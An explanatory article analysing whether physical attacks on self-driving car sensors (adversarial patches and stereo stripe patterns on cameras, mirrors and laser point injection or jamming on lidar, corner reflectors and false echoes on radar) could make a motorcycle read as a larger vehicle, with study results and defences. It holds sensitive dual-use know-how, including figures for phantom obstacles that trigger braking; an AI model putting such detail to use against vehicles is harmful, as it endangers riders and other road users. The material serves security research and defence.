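Researchers have tested patterns and lights on real objects, but seldom to make a camera system mistake one type of vehicle for another. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) surveys many such tests, including the first five in the table. The sheet on a pedestrian comes from *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), and the film on a model car comes from *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026).

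| What the researchers used | Real object | What the software reported |
|---|---|---|
| Printed pattern on a sign | stop sign | a different object |
| Sunlight reflected onto a sign | 30 km/h sign | 80 km/h sign |
| Poster on the road surface | empty road | an object |
| Picture on an electronic display | no road user | pedestrian or vehicle |
| Printed patch on a car's bonnet | car | nothing |
| A4 sheet on a pedestrian's chest | pedestrian | nothing |
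| Patterned film on a 1:18 model | model car | missed or mislabelled |

The clear changes of type all involve signs, which are the easiest case. A sign is flat and faces the camera. Only the printing distinguishes a 30 km/h sign from an 80 km/h sign, and an attacker can alter the printing. A motorcycle differs from a truck mostly in shape, which a printed pattern doesn't change.

The pedestrian test shows how much distance matters. The researchers filmed from a car moving at about 7 km/h towards a person holding a sheet of paper. When the sheet was blank, the detector found the person with a confidence above 0.9. When the sheet carried the pattern, YOLOv4-tiny, a small, fast network, missed the person continuously for more than two seconds, from 4 m away until the car touched them.

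The film on the model car succeeded in 66% to 73% of attempts, depending on the family of detector. In a separate experiment, its designers put a pattern tuned for an SUV on a sports car and a minibus, and it still worked. Scale models are convenient, since a 1:18 model 2 m away fills as much of the picture as a real car at 36 m. But they don't reproduce the effects of dirt, weather and sunlight on full-size panels. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) criticized earlier camouflage research for also using small models instead of real cars.

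*Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) describes digital tests in which a detector labelled cars as pedestrians in 147 altered driving sequences. The researchers made the sequences to compare their defence with PercepGuard, a system that checks whether an object's movement fits its label. They found the sequences hard to make, even though they could edit the images directly. The detector also mistook a large object for a smaller one, which is the opposite of mistaking a motorcycle for a larger vehicle.

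Light can have some of the same effects as printed patterns, and it is easier to switch off. Gupta and Passerone describe LEDs that flicker too fast for people to notice. Many cameras record an image row by row, so the flicker shows up as stripes across a traffic sign and changes how the software reads it. Other researchers made reflective patches that affect sign recognition only when a car's headlights hit them at night. Purdue University's *Purdue researchers uncover vulnerability in autonomous vehicle vision systems* (2025) describes DetStorm, a method that projected patterns to fill a car's cameras with fake objects and slow down its processing. *TPatch* (2024) describes a printed patch that stays harmless until an attacker triggers it with sound that distorts the camera's image. Its designers list three possible effects: changing an object's label, hiding objects and creating them.

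A pattern can sometimes change how a self-driving car drives without changing what type of vehicle it identifies. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a fixed camouflage that looks different from each angle, so a parked vehicle covered in it seems to move as the self-driving car passes. In tests on recorded scenes from nuScenes, this led to hard braking in up to 87.5% of cases.

That figure measures braking, but most of the others measure only detector errors. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites research in which attacks that caused misdetection more than 70% of the time had no effect on the complete driving system. The 66% to 73% for the model car is best read as an upper limit on what would happen in traffic.

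### Stripes that shift the distance

An attacker can also leave the label alone and go after the distance. A stereo system finds the same point in both pictures, measures the shift d between them in pixels, and calculates

Z = f·B / d

where B is the spacing between the cameras. With the example camera and a spacing of 0.3 m, the motorcycle at 30 m has a shift of 41 pixels. If its surface carries a repeating pattern, each stripe looks like its neighbour, and the software may pair a stripe in one picture with the wrong stripe in the other. A slip of 10 pixels one way gives a distance of 40 m. The same slip the other way gives 24 m.

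The University of Florida announcement *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026) describes a study of how repeated patterns can make a vehicle misjudge distance. A team led by Sara Rampazzi, working with two Japanese universities, found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. When the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, the perception system placed part of the car closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. Even a small pattern worked if it was in the right place, and ordinary objects such as striped fences can cause the same error by accident. The team also developed defences, including a change to conventional stereo software that recognises repeated patterns and prevents wrong matches. The announcement gives no distances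 or success rates, and the team will present the full study in November.

Other research suggests that stripes alone are not always enough. *DepthVanish* (Xing, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports in its abstract that repeated textures that worked well in digital tests performed poorly as physical patches. The attack became much stronger when the researchers left regular gaps between the repeats. The Florida team's success with a simple pattern may depend on its projector, its cameras or the software it tested.

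A wrong distance leads to a wrong size because the software uses distance to convert pixels into metres: W = w·Z / f. If the software placed the motorcycle at 66 m instead of 30 m, its 110 pixels would work out as 1.75 m, the width of a car. Distance and size errors always go in the same direction, so an object that seems farther away than it is also seems bigger.

The effect shown in the Florida demonstration would therefore make a motorcycle look smaller. If the software placed the motorcycle at 20 m, its calculated width would drop to about 0.5 m. The university says that a pattern can also make an obstacle appear farther away. To make the motorcycle seem as wide as a car, the pattern would have to reduce the stereo shift from 41 pixels to 19. The self-driving car would then calculate that it had more than twice as much room as it really had, which would put the rider in more danger. Even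 then, a network that classifies vehicles by appearance could still label it a motorcycle, despite the impossible width.

### What carries over to a motorcycle

Most published patterns were applied to broad, smooth surfaces. *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation* (2024), which concerns distance estimates from a single camera, covers a vehicle's whole surface with its pattern because flat patches work poorly when the angle and distance vary. From behind, a motorcycle and rider consist of a number plate, a tyre, some bodywork and a jacket, with gaps between them. At 30 m, a rider's back about 0.45 m wide and 0.6 m high covers roughly 60 × 80 pixels, compared with about 240 × 190 for the rear of a car.

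To fill as much of the picture at 30 m as it did at 4 m, the A4 sheet would have to be about 1.6 m wide, twice the width of the motorcycle, and 2.2 m tall. A pattern designed to work at longer distances might not have to be that large, but the pedestrian result doesn't show that.

Leaning and movement make it harder to deceive a camera with a pattern on a motorcycle or its rider, problems that don't arise with a car body or a traffic sign. In a bend, the motorcycle and everything on it tilt, while the cameras stay level. Stereo software usually searches along horizontal rows, and vertical stripes that lean 40 degrees repeat about 30% farther apart along each row, which changes the size of the error. An attacker could tune an adversarial pattern for such tilts, but its effect in each view would be weaker. A jacket also folds and flaps, and the rider moves around on the seat.

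The motorcycle's outline is a bigger obstacle. Patterns and projected light need a surface, so they can change only the pixels that the motorcycle and rider already fill. The road and sky stay visible on both sides, which is good evidence that the object is narrow. A detector can still make a mistake because it has learned to estimate an object's box and doesn't measure it, but in none of the tests above did one detect a truck where there was something the width of a motorcycle. A rider could fix a wide panel to the back, but then the motorcycle would really be wide, and the car would be right to leave more room.

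A picture of a car's rear on a panel 0.8 m wide would avoid the outline problem, because it would match a real car 66 m away. This is a daytime version of the tail-light theory and has the same weakness. The panel would be in the wrong place relative to the road for a car that far away, the lane would look too wide for it, and a second camera would let the software measure its true distance of 30 m. Most of these clues fade at night for a car without stereo vision, so this kind of mistake is most plausible in the dark. In daylight, a pattern on a motorcycle seems more likely to make the software miss the rider than report a truck.

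## Can a motorcycle be made to look like a larger vehicle to lidar?

Lidar measures distance directly, so a small nearby object doesn't look like a large distant one, as it can to a camera. Paint and printed patterns also matter less, because a lidar point records only where a surface is and how strongly it reflects. To make a motorcycle seem as wide as a car, someone would have to make points appear in the empty space on either side of it.

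### How many points are missing?

The number of points an object returns depends on its size and distance:

N ≈ W·H / (Z²·α·β)

Here N is the number of points, W and H are the width and height of the side facing the lidar, Z is the distance, and α and β are the horizontal and vertical steps between beams, in radians. The figures below assume steps of 0.2 degrees horizontally and 0.4 degrees vertically, both twice as large as in the earlier example. At 30 m, neighbouring beams land about 10 cm apart horizontally and 21 cm apart vertically. The rear of a car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m tall returns about 17 columns of 7 points, or about 120 points. A motorcycle and rider of the same height and 0.8 m wide return about 55, minus a few that pass through the gaps around the rider's waist and the wheel. The truck in the table is 2.5 m wide and 4 m tall.

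| Distance | Motorcycle and rider | Car | Points to add for a car | Truck | Angle the car's rear spans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 220 | 490 | 270 | 1,820 | 6.9° |
| 30 m | 55 | 120 | 65 | 460 | 3.4° |
| 60 m | 14 | 30 | 16 | 115 | 1.7° |

At 30 m, the missing points form two strips, each half a metre (about five lidar columns) wide. The number of points needed falls to a quarter each time the distance doubles, from 270 at 15 m to 16 at 60 m. The disguise therefore needs the fewest points when the motorcycle is far away and its label has little effect on braking. Imitating a truck at 30 m takes about 400 extra points, most of them above the rider's head.

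The label can also depend on how the points are spread out. A car half hidden behind another vehicle can return 55 points too, and software may still recognise it from their spread. There are three ways to change the spread around a motorcycle: attaching a solid shape, redirecting the lidar's beams with a mirror, or sending false laser pulses into the sensor.

### Carrying a panel or a mirror

A panel 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m tall on the back of a motorcycle would return about the same points as a car when seen from directly behind. The lidar would be measuring correctly, since the motorcycle would be that wide, so a defence against false signals would not detect the panel. The imitation is weaker from an angle. Seen from 20 degrees to one side, a car 4.5 m long shows a flank that looks about 1.5 m wide, while a flat panel shows almost none. The panel would also make the motorcycle hard to ride,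 because at 20 m/s the extra 1.5 m² facing the wind would add more than 400 newtons of drag, about the weight of a 40 kg load. An open frame would catch less wind, but most of the lidar's beams would pass between its bars.

An attached shape can also hide a vehicle from lidar. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) describes an experiment in which an object designed for this purpose, placed on a vehicle's roof, made lidar software miss the whole vehicle 80% of the time. An ordinary panel might not have this effect, but a rider who attached an odd shape couldn't be sure that the software would report something larger.

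Mirrors work differently. Lidar software places every point straight along the outgoing beam, even if the beam has bounced. If a beam travels a distance d₁ to a mirror and d₂ from there to a wall, and then returns the same way, the software records a point at

d = d₁ + d₂

in the direction of the mirror. With the mirror 10 m away and the wall 5 m from the mirror, the point appears 5 m behind the mirror, where there may be nothing at all.

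In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) tested this with a car that carried a 128-laser Ouster lidar and ran the Autoware driving software. The car approached an intersection from about 20 m away at 8 km/h, with mirror tiles on a board at the corner. With two tiles, totaling 0.18 m², Autoware reported an unknown object. With four tiles it reported a car with 65% confidence, and with six tiles, about 0.6 m², the confidence rose to 74%. When Autoware was driving, the test vehicle stopped for this nonexistent car. In separate tests, a mirror in front of a traffic cone 4 m away made the cone disappear from the point cloud.

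A few mirrors can create a false car, but its lidar points appear only in directions the mirrors cover, so a mirror no wider than the motorcycle adds no points in the empty space on either side. If the motorcycle were 30 m ahead, a flat mirror facing straight back would reflect the self-driving car's own front, which would appear to be 60 m away. Tilting the mirror by one degree would turn the reflected beams by two degrees, so they would land about a metre to one side. The mirror would also eliminate lidar points from any part of the motorcycle it covered, so the software might fail to detect the rider.

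Distance is another problem. Yahia and colleagues fitted formulas to their measurements and used the formulas in a driving simulator, where a small mirror 4 m away produced about 200 false points. A mirror more than three times as large, at 7 m and a different angle, produced about 25. Their tests provide little evidence about mirrors at 30 m. A roadside mirror could put a phantom next to a passing motorcycle, but only while the car, mirror and motorcycle were in the right positions.

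Coded pulses, a defence against false laser light, don't help against mirrors, because a mirror reflects the lidar's own light. Yahia and colleagues propose training software to recognise mirror-like reflections by the strength and width of the returning pulse. They have not built this software, which would need a large collection of recordings labelled by material. They did try a thermal camera, which found no warm object where the lidar placed the phantom. This check works less well on hot days, when a real vehicle stands out less from the road.

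### Adding points with a laser

Light travels 30 cm in a nanosecond, and a lidar pulse goes out and back, so an echo that arrives 1 nanosecond later makes a point appear 15 cm farther away. An attacker who controls when a false pulse arrives therefore controls how far away the false point appears.

The sensor takes the point's direction from where its laser was aiming at that moment. Light sent from the motorcycle can therefore produce a point half a metre beside it, if the light arrives while the lidar is scanning that spot and the receiver accepts light from slightly off to one side. Injection is more relevant here than mirrors because it can create points where the motorcycle isn't.

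Petit and colleagues demonstrated a simple version in 2015 by replaying a lidar's pulses from another position. According to *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019), the false points appeared farther away than the replaying equipment. This is because the equipment can't replay a pulse before receiving it. In 2017 Shin and colleagues produced points nearer than their equipment. The lidar they targeted fired in a regular sequence, so they could send light timed for a pulse it had yet to fire. They produced at most 10 points, in a single horizontal row.

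Cao and colleagues raised that to about 100 points, about 60 of them stable. These covered 8 degrees horizontally, more than twice the 3.4 degrees spanned by a car's rear at 30 m. Their target was a Velodyne VLP-16, an older lidar with 16 lasers stacked 2 degrees apart. They worked indoors and wrote that only road tests could show whether anyone could aim precisely enough at a moving car's lidar.

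Aiming is hard because the target is small. A bump that tips the laser by half a degree moves its beam 26 cm at 30 m, which is enough to miss the sensor. Movement also disrupts the timing. If a car is turning at 10 degrees per second and its lidar scans ten times a second, the lidar turns by one degree between scans, so a pattern timed for the previous scan would land half a metre to the side at 30 m. If the car is also gaining on the motorcycle at 2 m/s, the gap shrinks by 20 cm per scan, and the timing has to change by 1.3 nanoseconds each time.

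Two vehicles travelling at the same speed avoid some of this difficulty. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on lidar, describes *PLA-LiDAR*, a 2023 project that injected thousands of points in chosen shapes. The project included a test in which the attacking and target vehicles moved at similar speeds. A motorcycle keeping a steady distance ahead of a self-driving car would be in a similar situation until one of them braked or turned.

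### How 60 points can pass for a car

Cao and colleagues first added recorded patterns of points to data from a 64-laser lidar, without tailoring them to the software. They then tried 100 directions and 100 random shapes. Baidu's Apollo software reported no obstacle in any of these trials. Next, they used their knowledge of Apollo's internals to calculate where to put the points. With 60 points, they created a phantom obstacle 2 to 8 m ahead in about 75% of attempts. In Apollo's simulator, a car braked from 43 km/h to a stop within a second in response to a phantom.

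Apollo labelled every successful phantom a vehicle, although the researchers hadn't aimed for any particular type. It also grouped false points with real ones, in one case combining 20 injected points with reflections from the road into an obstacle of 283 points. Similar software might also group false points with those from a real motorcycle, as the disguise would require.

It is surprising that 60 points were enough, because a real car 5 to 8 m ahead returns about 2,000 points and spans about 15 degrees, according to Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*. They suspected that the software had learned to recognise cars from a few points because other vehicles often hide part of a car and distant cars return few points. This is useful in traffic, but the software did not check whether a car with few points was actually distant or partly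 hidden.

To test this, they took 100 cars partly hidden by other objects from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, and moved each car's points to an unobstructed spot 5 to 8 m ahead. All three detectors, including a newer version of Apollo's, still found every car, and their confidence scores barely changed. The same happened with 100 cars that were originally more than 30 m away. One pattern of only 38 points was enough to fool all three detectors.

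The attack based on this finding succeeded more than 80% of the time when it used over 60 points, and the attacker needed no knowledge of the software. Sun and colleagues could inject up to 200 points into a VLP-16 lidar in the laboratory, but they measured the success rate by adding points to recordings, and their physical trials were only preliminary.

A motorcycle at 30 m already returns nearly as many points as these phantoms, and another 60 would almost fill the missing strips. But this comparison overstates what the attacker could do. A VLP-16's beams are 2 degrees apart, so at 30 m they land more than a metre apart vertically, and only one or two rows can hit something 1.5 m tall. Cao and colleagues note that their equipment couldn't fire fast enough to cover more rows on a 64-laser lidar. If it reached one row in four on the example lidar, it would cover about two of the seven rows,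 or 20 of the 65 missing points.

Partial coverage might still fool a detector that accepts half-hidden cars. But a motorcycle with a few points on either side also resembles a motorcycle in front of a partly hidden car, so the software could report an extra vehicle and still label the motorcycle correctly. Neither team tried to make the software mistake a real vehicle for another type.

### Checking whether beams pass through

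Sun and colleagues also used the missing points to build a defence, which they called CARLO. A solid car stops most of the beams that reach it. If many beams cross a supposed car and return from the road or a wall behind it, much of the box must be empty. CARLO calculates

g = points behind the box / all points in the directions that the box covers

In the motorcycle example, about 120 beams cross a car-sized box at 30 m. The motorcycle stops 55 of them, and the attacker supplies false points for 20. If the other 45 return from something farther away, g is 45/120, or about 0.38. It should be much lower for a real car. In doubtful cases, CARLO runs a slower check that divides the box into cells 25 cm across and estimates how many the beams passed through unobstructed.

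CARLO cut the attack's average success rate to 5.5%. It rarely rejected real vehicles, and only ones at least 40 m away. A second defence, SVF, has to be built into the detector from the start. It scores each point using a view from the lidar's position, where gaps in a phantom are easier to find, and passes the scores to the rest of the network. SVF cut the success rate to 2.3%. Neither defence failed against a simulated adaptive attacker who knew about them, but this attacker could only move or turn a whole pattern, not rearrange its points.

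Both defences were tuned to phantoms a few metres away, where a real car returns 2,000 points and the attacker can fake only 200. At 30 m a real car returns only 120 points, so an attacker who could place 65 accurately would leave few beams passing through. A solid panel would also pass the check. If there is only sky behind the box, beams that pass through it return no points, which leaves CARLO with less evidence that the box is empty.

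CARLO is meant to discard phantoms. If a car-sized box failed its check but contained a real motorcycle, discarding the box would remove the motorcycle and its rider from the object list, unless the detector had also reported them separately. A safer system would keep the object and treat its size as uncertain.

### Lidars that vary their pulses

A lidar can also reject false points before any software looks for vehicles. Injecting these points depends on knowing when the lidar will fire, so many newer models vary the interval between pulses. If the interval varies by 20 nanoseconds, points meant to form a flat surface scatter over 3 m of depth. Equipment on the motorcycle could instead respond to each pulse as it arrives, but this wouldn't fill the strips beside the motorcycle, because the equipment can't detect the beams that scan them.

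Some newer lidars also use pulse fingerprinting, in which the sensor gives each pulse a pattern and accepts only echoes that match. With 16 equally likely patterns, an attacker who guessed would get about 4 of the 65 missing points accepted.

In 2024 Takami Sato and colleagues, from the University of California, Irvine and Keio University in Japan, published tests of nine lidars from both generations. Their equipment could inject more than 7,000 points, but injecting a chosen pattern worked only on first-generation lidars, as Sato explains in Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks*. This is the strongest evidence against a laser disguise working on a newer car, because an attacker who can't control where the points land can't give a motorcycle the outline of a car.

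The researchers could still hide objects from newer lidars. They fired pulses at the sensor at a much higher rate than its own, which replaced real echoes with noise. They didn't need to know when the sensor would fire, and they made five real cars disappear this way. Pulse fingerprinting resisted this attack, but in 2025 the team published a version that fires only while the lidar is scanning the target, and it worked against fingerprinting too. They combined it with a system that tracked a moving car and aimed the laser automatically, to show that such attacks were feasible at driving speed.

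*ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) lists the removal rates that Sato's team measured in 2025. The attack removed 97% of the lidar points across a sector 10 degrees wide and all of them across 20 degrees. At 30 m, a 10-degree sector is more than 5 m wide, so the attack would erase the motorcycle and the road on both sides of it. The attack didn't fire on every scan because the equipment sometimes missed the lidar's pulses. Sato's team also found that 1,000 false points arranged as a wall were enough to trigger emergency braking.

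Jamming of this kind is hard to undo in software because the false points look statistically like real ones and the noise leaves no trace of the original scene, according to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026). Most lidars keep only the distances they calculate from the returning light. The paper proposes recording the whole light signal and using a neural network to reconstruct the scene from it.

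Other sensor defences have drawbacks. Shin and colleagues suggested narrowing the angle from which the receiver accepts light, which would make it harder to place false points to one side. Cao and colleagues warn that this also reduces the lidar's range and sensitivity, and that random firing makes the sensor more complex. They also mention switching off the transmitter at random moments, so that any pulse the sensor then receives must come from another source. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) reports that none of Shin's proposals met all of its criteria for a good defence, which include detecting an attack quickly. None of these measures would expose a solid panel or a mirror, because both return the lidar's own light.

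### The ATLAS benchmark

If false points get past the sensor, the outcome depends on the detection software. *ATLAS*, published in June 2026, tested nine detectors with simulated attacks on recordings from Waymo's cars. The researchers copied the points of real vehicles into other scenes and worked out which beams each copy would block. The table compares the *ATLAS* results with those of the two earlier studies.

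| | Cao and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | *ATLAS* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Distance of the phantom | 2–8 m | 5–8 m | 15–20 m |
| False points | 60 | more than 60 | 100–1,000 |
| Attacker needs the software's details | yes | no | no |
| Success rate | about 75% | more than 80% | 7% to 54% |

The lower rates in the last column may reflect a stricter test rather than better detectors. *ATLAS* counted a phantom as a success only if the detector's box matched it closely, with an intersection over union of at least 0.7. Sun and colleagues required only that the detector report a vehicle at the target location. A phantom with a badly drawn box would fail the *ATLAS* test but could still make a car brake. The *ATLAS* threshold also makes the attacks that remove points look more effective, at 50% to 100%, because a real car with a badly drawn box counts as hidden.

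In *ATLAS*, detectors that did better on ordinary driving data tended to be easier to fool with added points. The densest stationary phantoms succeeded 32% of the time against one of the weakest detectors and 54% against one of the strongest. Zhang, Panse and colleagues suspect a common training method in which engineers paste extra vehicles into recorded scenes, often without regard to which beams they would block. A detector trained on such data may learn to accept vehicles that couldn't physically produce those points. The researchers checked another possible cause by giving one detector a memory of which spaces were occupied. It coped better with missing points but was usually fooled slightly more often by added ones, which fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. One of the nine detectors also used camera images, and phantoms fooled it 11% to 37% of the time, even without the frustum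 attack, which lines up false points with a real object in the camera's view.

A motorcycle riding ahead is most like the phantoms that kept a constant distance from the car. Those succeeded 7% to 39% of the time, compared with 14% to 54% for phantoms fixed to one spot on the road. Detectors that combined several scans still relied mainly on the latest one. In a simulated attack that removed points, one such detector missed its target in about 90% of cases when all four of its scans were affected. That fell to about 15% once the newest scan was unaffected. If adding points had the same effect, a disguise that worked on only some scans would make the motorcycle's label change from scan to scan, which can disrupt tracking.

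The benchmark assumes that the lidar accepts the false points, and its results have not yet been checked with real equipment. Its success rates therefore apply when the lidar lacks random or coded pulses, or when the attacker has defeated them. The benchmark also does not test false points placed around a real motorcycle. The success rate there could be higher, because the false points would add to those from a solid object, or lower, because the motorcycle's own points would still favour the correct label.

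## Can a motorcycle be made to look like a larger vehicle to radar?

A metal reflector small enough to hold in one hand can give a motorcycle as strong a radar echo as a car, but echo strength is a poor guide to vehicle type. Radar software can also use an echo's depth, width, height and mix of speeds, none of which a reflector imitates. Researchers have made radars misjudge distance and speed, detect objects that weren't there and miss real ones, but none of the four attacks described below made a radar mistake one type of vehicle for another. These attacks matter for cars that carry radar, such as Waymo's and Zoox's, but not for a Tesla Cybercab, which has none.

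### How strong is a motorcycle's echo?

The power that a radar receives from an object is

P = Pₜ·Gₜ·Gᵣ·σ·λ² / ((4π)³·d⁴)

as *A Simulation Method for MMW Radar Sensing in Traffic Intersection* (2022) sets out. Here Pₜ is the transmitted power, Gₜ and Gᵣ describe how tightly the two antennas focus, λ is the wavelength and d the distance. The object enters the formula only through σ, its radar cross-section, which is the area of an ideal reflector that would return the same echo. Engineers usually state it in dBsm, or 10·log₁₀(σ / 1 m²), so 10 m² is 10 dBsm and 100 m² is 20 dBsm. The cross-section can be very different from the object's real area. A flat metal panel facing the radar has a huge one, and the same panel tilted away has almost none.

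The power of a radar echo falls with the fourth power of distance, so a motorcycle with a cross-section of 10 m² at 30 m returns as much power as a 60 m² car at 47 m. CopRadar's *Radar Cross Section (RCS)*, a web page about police speed radar, warns motorcyclists that an officer may mistake their echo for that of a more distant vehicle. Car radar measures distance separately, from the frequency gap between its outgoing and returning chirps, so its software can correct for distance and estimate the cross-section.

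The best recent radar measurements of cars and trucks are in *Passenger Vehicle Surrogate Test Target Radar Return Repeatability*, a report for NHTSA by Zeits, Nagy and colleagues (2025). They drove a robotic cart carrying two commercial 77 GHz car radars towards and around nine real vehicles. They compared the echoes with an international standard for dummy cars used in braking tests, which sets limits on how strong a small car's smoothed echo should be from each angle.

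Five passenger vehicles, from a hatchback to a pickup, stayed within the limits for at least 96% of the approach from behind. The tractor unit of an articulated truck, with no trailer, did too. A school bus stayed within them for only 39% of the approach on one radar and 51% on the other. A tractor with its trailer did so for 81% and 74%. Zeits and colleagues suggest that the larger vehicles return stronger echoes because their backs are flat. If so, the strength of the echo depends more on the shape of a vehicle's rear than on its overall size.

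Figures for motorcycles are harder to find. For *Automotive radar target characterization* (2013), Geary, Colburn and colleagues measured a motorcycle, a sedan, a truck, a van and a bicycle at 76 to 81 GHz in a chamber built to absorb stray echoes. *Euro NCAP's First Step Toward Rider Safety with New Car-to-Motorcyclist Scenarios*, by Damon, Garcia and Palao, describes measurements of eight motorcycles with two 77 GHz radars. Engineers used the results to set limits for a dummy motorcycle. CopRadar lists 10 m² for a motorcycle, although a comparison elsewhere on the page implies about 15 m². Its values are rough and are for police radar, which uses lower frequencies.

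The table sets these figures beside a corner reflector, which consists of three metal plates meeting at right angles, like the inside corner of a box. It sends radio waves back towards their source from a wide range of directions. Its greatest cross-section is

σ = 4πa⁴ / (3λ²)

where a is the length of the edges along which the plates meet. At 77 GHz the wavelength is 3.9 mm, so a reflector with 10 cm edges has a cross-section of about 28 m².

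| Object | Cross-section | In dBsm |
|---|---|---|
| Small car from behind, limits at 77 GHz | 1.6 to 320 m² | 2 to 25 |
| Small car from 30 degrees off the rear, limits at 77 GHz | 0.3 to 16 m² | −5 to 12 |
| Small car from the side, limits at 77 GHz | 20 to 1,000 m² | 13 to 30 |
| Motorcycle, police radar | 10 to 15 m² | 10 to 12 |
| Mid-size car, police radar | 60 m² | 18 |
| Full-size pickup, police radar | 200 m² | 23 |
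| Corner reflector with 10 cm edges, calculated | 28 m² | 14 |

Doubling the edges to 20 cm multiplies the cross-section by 16, to about 440 m², which is above the upper limit for a small car from behind. But formulas like this can mislead at short range. Microcontroller Tips' *Improved estimation of automotive radar signal strength* gives a cross-section of 75 dBsm, or about 30 million m², for the back of a delivery truck 2 m wide and 3 m high, treated as a perfect mirror. The calculation assumes that the radar is far enough away for its waves to arrive almost flat, which means several kilometres for a surface of that size. For the 10 cm reflector it means about 10 m, so 28 m² is a reasonable estimate at 30 m.

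A motorcycle of 10 m² carrying the reflector would have a combined cross-section of about 38 m² on average, more than the 30 m² that CopRadar lists for a small car. But even without the reflector, the motorcycle's 10 m² (10 dBsm) is well inside the range for a small car seen from behind. Software that classified vehicles by signal strength alone would confuse motorcycles with cars in ordinary traffic, so its designers have good reason to use other clues.

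### What the reflector leaves out

One of those clues is depth. The test radar that Patel and colleagues used has a bandwidth B of 1 GHz, which gives it a depth resolution of c / (2B), or 15 cm. The echo from a 4.5 m car can therefore spread over as many as 30 range cells (steps of distance), while the echo from a reflector fills one or two.

Most of the car's 30 cells are faint. The standard that Zeits and colleagues used requires a dummy car to return 86% to 95% of its power from roughly the outermost metre of its body and 2% to 14% from farther inside. The reflector would make a motorcycle's profile less like a car's, because about three-quarters of the combined echo would come from a single point.

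Width is a weaker clue on older radars. At 30 m, the same test radar's blur is 3.5 m, too large to tell a motorcycle from a car by width. At 10 m, the blur shrinks to 1.2 m, so the car extends into neighbouring directions but the motorcycle doesn't, however strong its echo is.

Radar can also estimate height, even with antennas that measure direction only from side to side. *Radar Classification of Vehicles Using a Ground-Reflection Model* (2023) describes a method that uses reflections from the road. Some of the signal travels straight to the vehicle and some bounces off the road first. The two paths differ slightly in length, so the signals alternately reinforce and cancel each other as the distance changes. If the radar and the reflecting part of the vehicle are both 0.5 m above the road, this cycle repeats about twice as the distance shrinks from 60 m to 30 m. If the reflecting part is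 2.5 m above the road, it repeats about eleven times.

The researchers tested the method on one truck, 3.45 m tall, and one car, 1.5 m tall, both driving at 50 km/h. Their echoes differed most at greater heights, especially when the back of the truck faced the radar. This is a small sample, but the physics applies to any reflector. A reflector mounted on a motorcycle would register at its real height, so it would need a mast to imitate the upper part of a truck.

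Radar can also use a vehicle's turning wheels to help identify it. The top of a rolling wheel moves forward at twice the vehicle's speed, and the point touching the road is momentarily still. At 20 m/s, the wheel's echoes can show speeds up to 20 m/s above or below that of the body. Engineers call this spread micro-Doppler. *Doppler-Resilient 802.11ad-Based Ultra-Short Range Automotive Joint Radar-Communications System* (2019) presents recordings of a pedestrian, a bicycle and a car at 7.5 GHz, each with a distinctive pattern. When the car turned in front of the radar, its left and right wheels followed different curves and showed very different speeds.

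When a car with its left and right wheels 1.5 m apart turns at 5 m/s on a curve of 10 m radius, its outer wheels move about 0.75 m/s faster than its inner wheels. A radar that measures for 15 milliseconds at a time, as Patel's did, can separate speeds 0.13 m/s apart. A motorcycle's wheels are in line, so it has no left and right wheels to compare.

### How well do dummy vehicles imitate real ones?

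Companies that make crash-test dummies have spent years developing soft vehicles that register as real on a car's sensors, so that engineers can test automatic braking without wrecking anything. *HiFi Radar Target* (Karlsson, Toss and colleagues, 2018) explains why a dummy that looks right to a person can look wrong to radar. A vehicle's echo comes mainly from a few "hot spots" that happen to reflect strongly towards the receiver. Hidden metal supports in a soft dummy can produce echoes that are too strong, while its fabrics are nearly transparent at 77 GHz. A fabric cover that gave a motorcycle the outline of a car would therefore do little to its radar signature.

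A dummy can pass for a small car on radar, but the soft dummy car that Zeits and colleagues tested was itself the size of a car. They made 15 sets of approaches to its rear with two radars, each set covering three sensor heights, and the dummy met the limits in 29 of the 30 results. It did slightly worse on where in its body the echoes came from. When the radars circled it, 10 of 30 results missed a limit on depth. Seven of those missed by less than one percentage point, because slightly too much of the power came from the outermost part of the body, where most of it belongs.

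Individual features are easier to fake. The first dummy motorcycles had wheels that didn't turn, so they lacked the micro-Doppler signal of turning wheels, which Damon and colleagues note can be "an important identification characteristic for the radar". By 2022, suppliers had developed a device that imitates this signal and adjusts it to the dummy's speed. *Soft Motorcycle 360 approved by Euro NCAP* (Atkinson, 2023) describes a newer dummy with wheels that rotate. Someone disguising a motorcycle as a car would have to add a car's wheel signal and mask the motorcycle's own.

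### What a radar classifier learns

Older software reduces the radar data to a sparse set of points, groups the points that lie close together and judges an object's type from the shape of its group. Patel and colleagues argue that this discards much of the useful information. Their neural network used the pattern of echo strengths in a patch 5 m deep, centred on the object's strongest echo. Fading out everything more than 2.5 m from the centre suppressed echoes from neighbouring objects, which raised the network's accuracy from about 60% to 65%.

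With software like this, a reflector on a motorcycle would probably become the centre of the patch, but the cells around it would still lack the weaker echoes that a car produces. The network might then label the object a motorcycle, a car or something else, because few of its training examples would resemble the pattern. Patel and colleagues did not test this.

RODNet, a more recent network, takes a series of maps showing echo strength by distance and direction, and the series also contains information about movement. RODNet was the main target in the 2023 study of reflecting objects discussed below.

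### Sending back a false echo

An attacker with a transmitter can change more than the strength of an echo. Because radar turns a frequency gap into a distance, a device that returns the chirp with its frequency altered by Δf changes the calculated distance by

ΔR = c·Δf / (2S)

where S is the rate at which the chirp rises. Delaying the signal could only make the device seem farther away, but changing its frequency can also make it seem closer.

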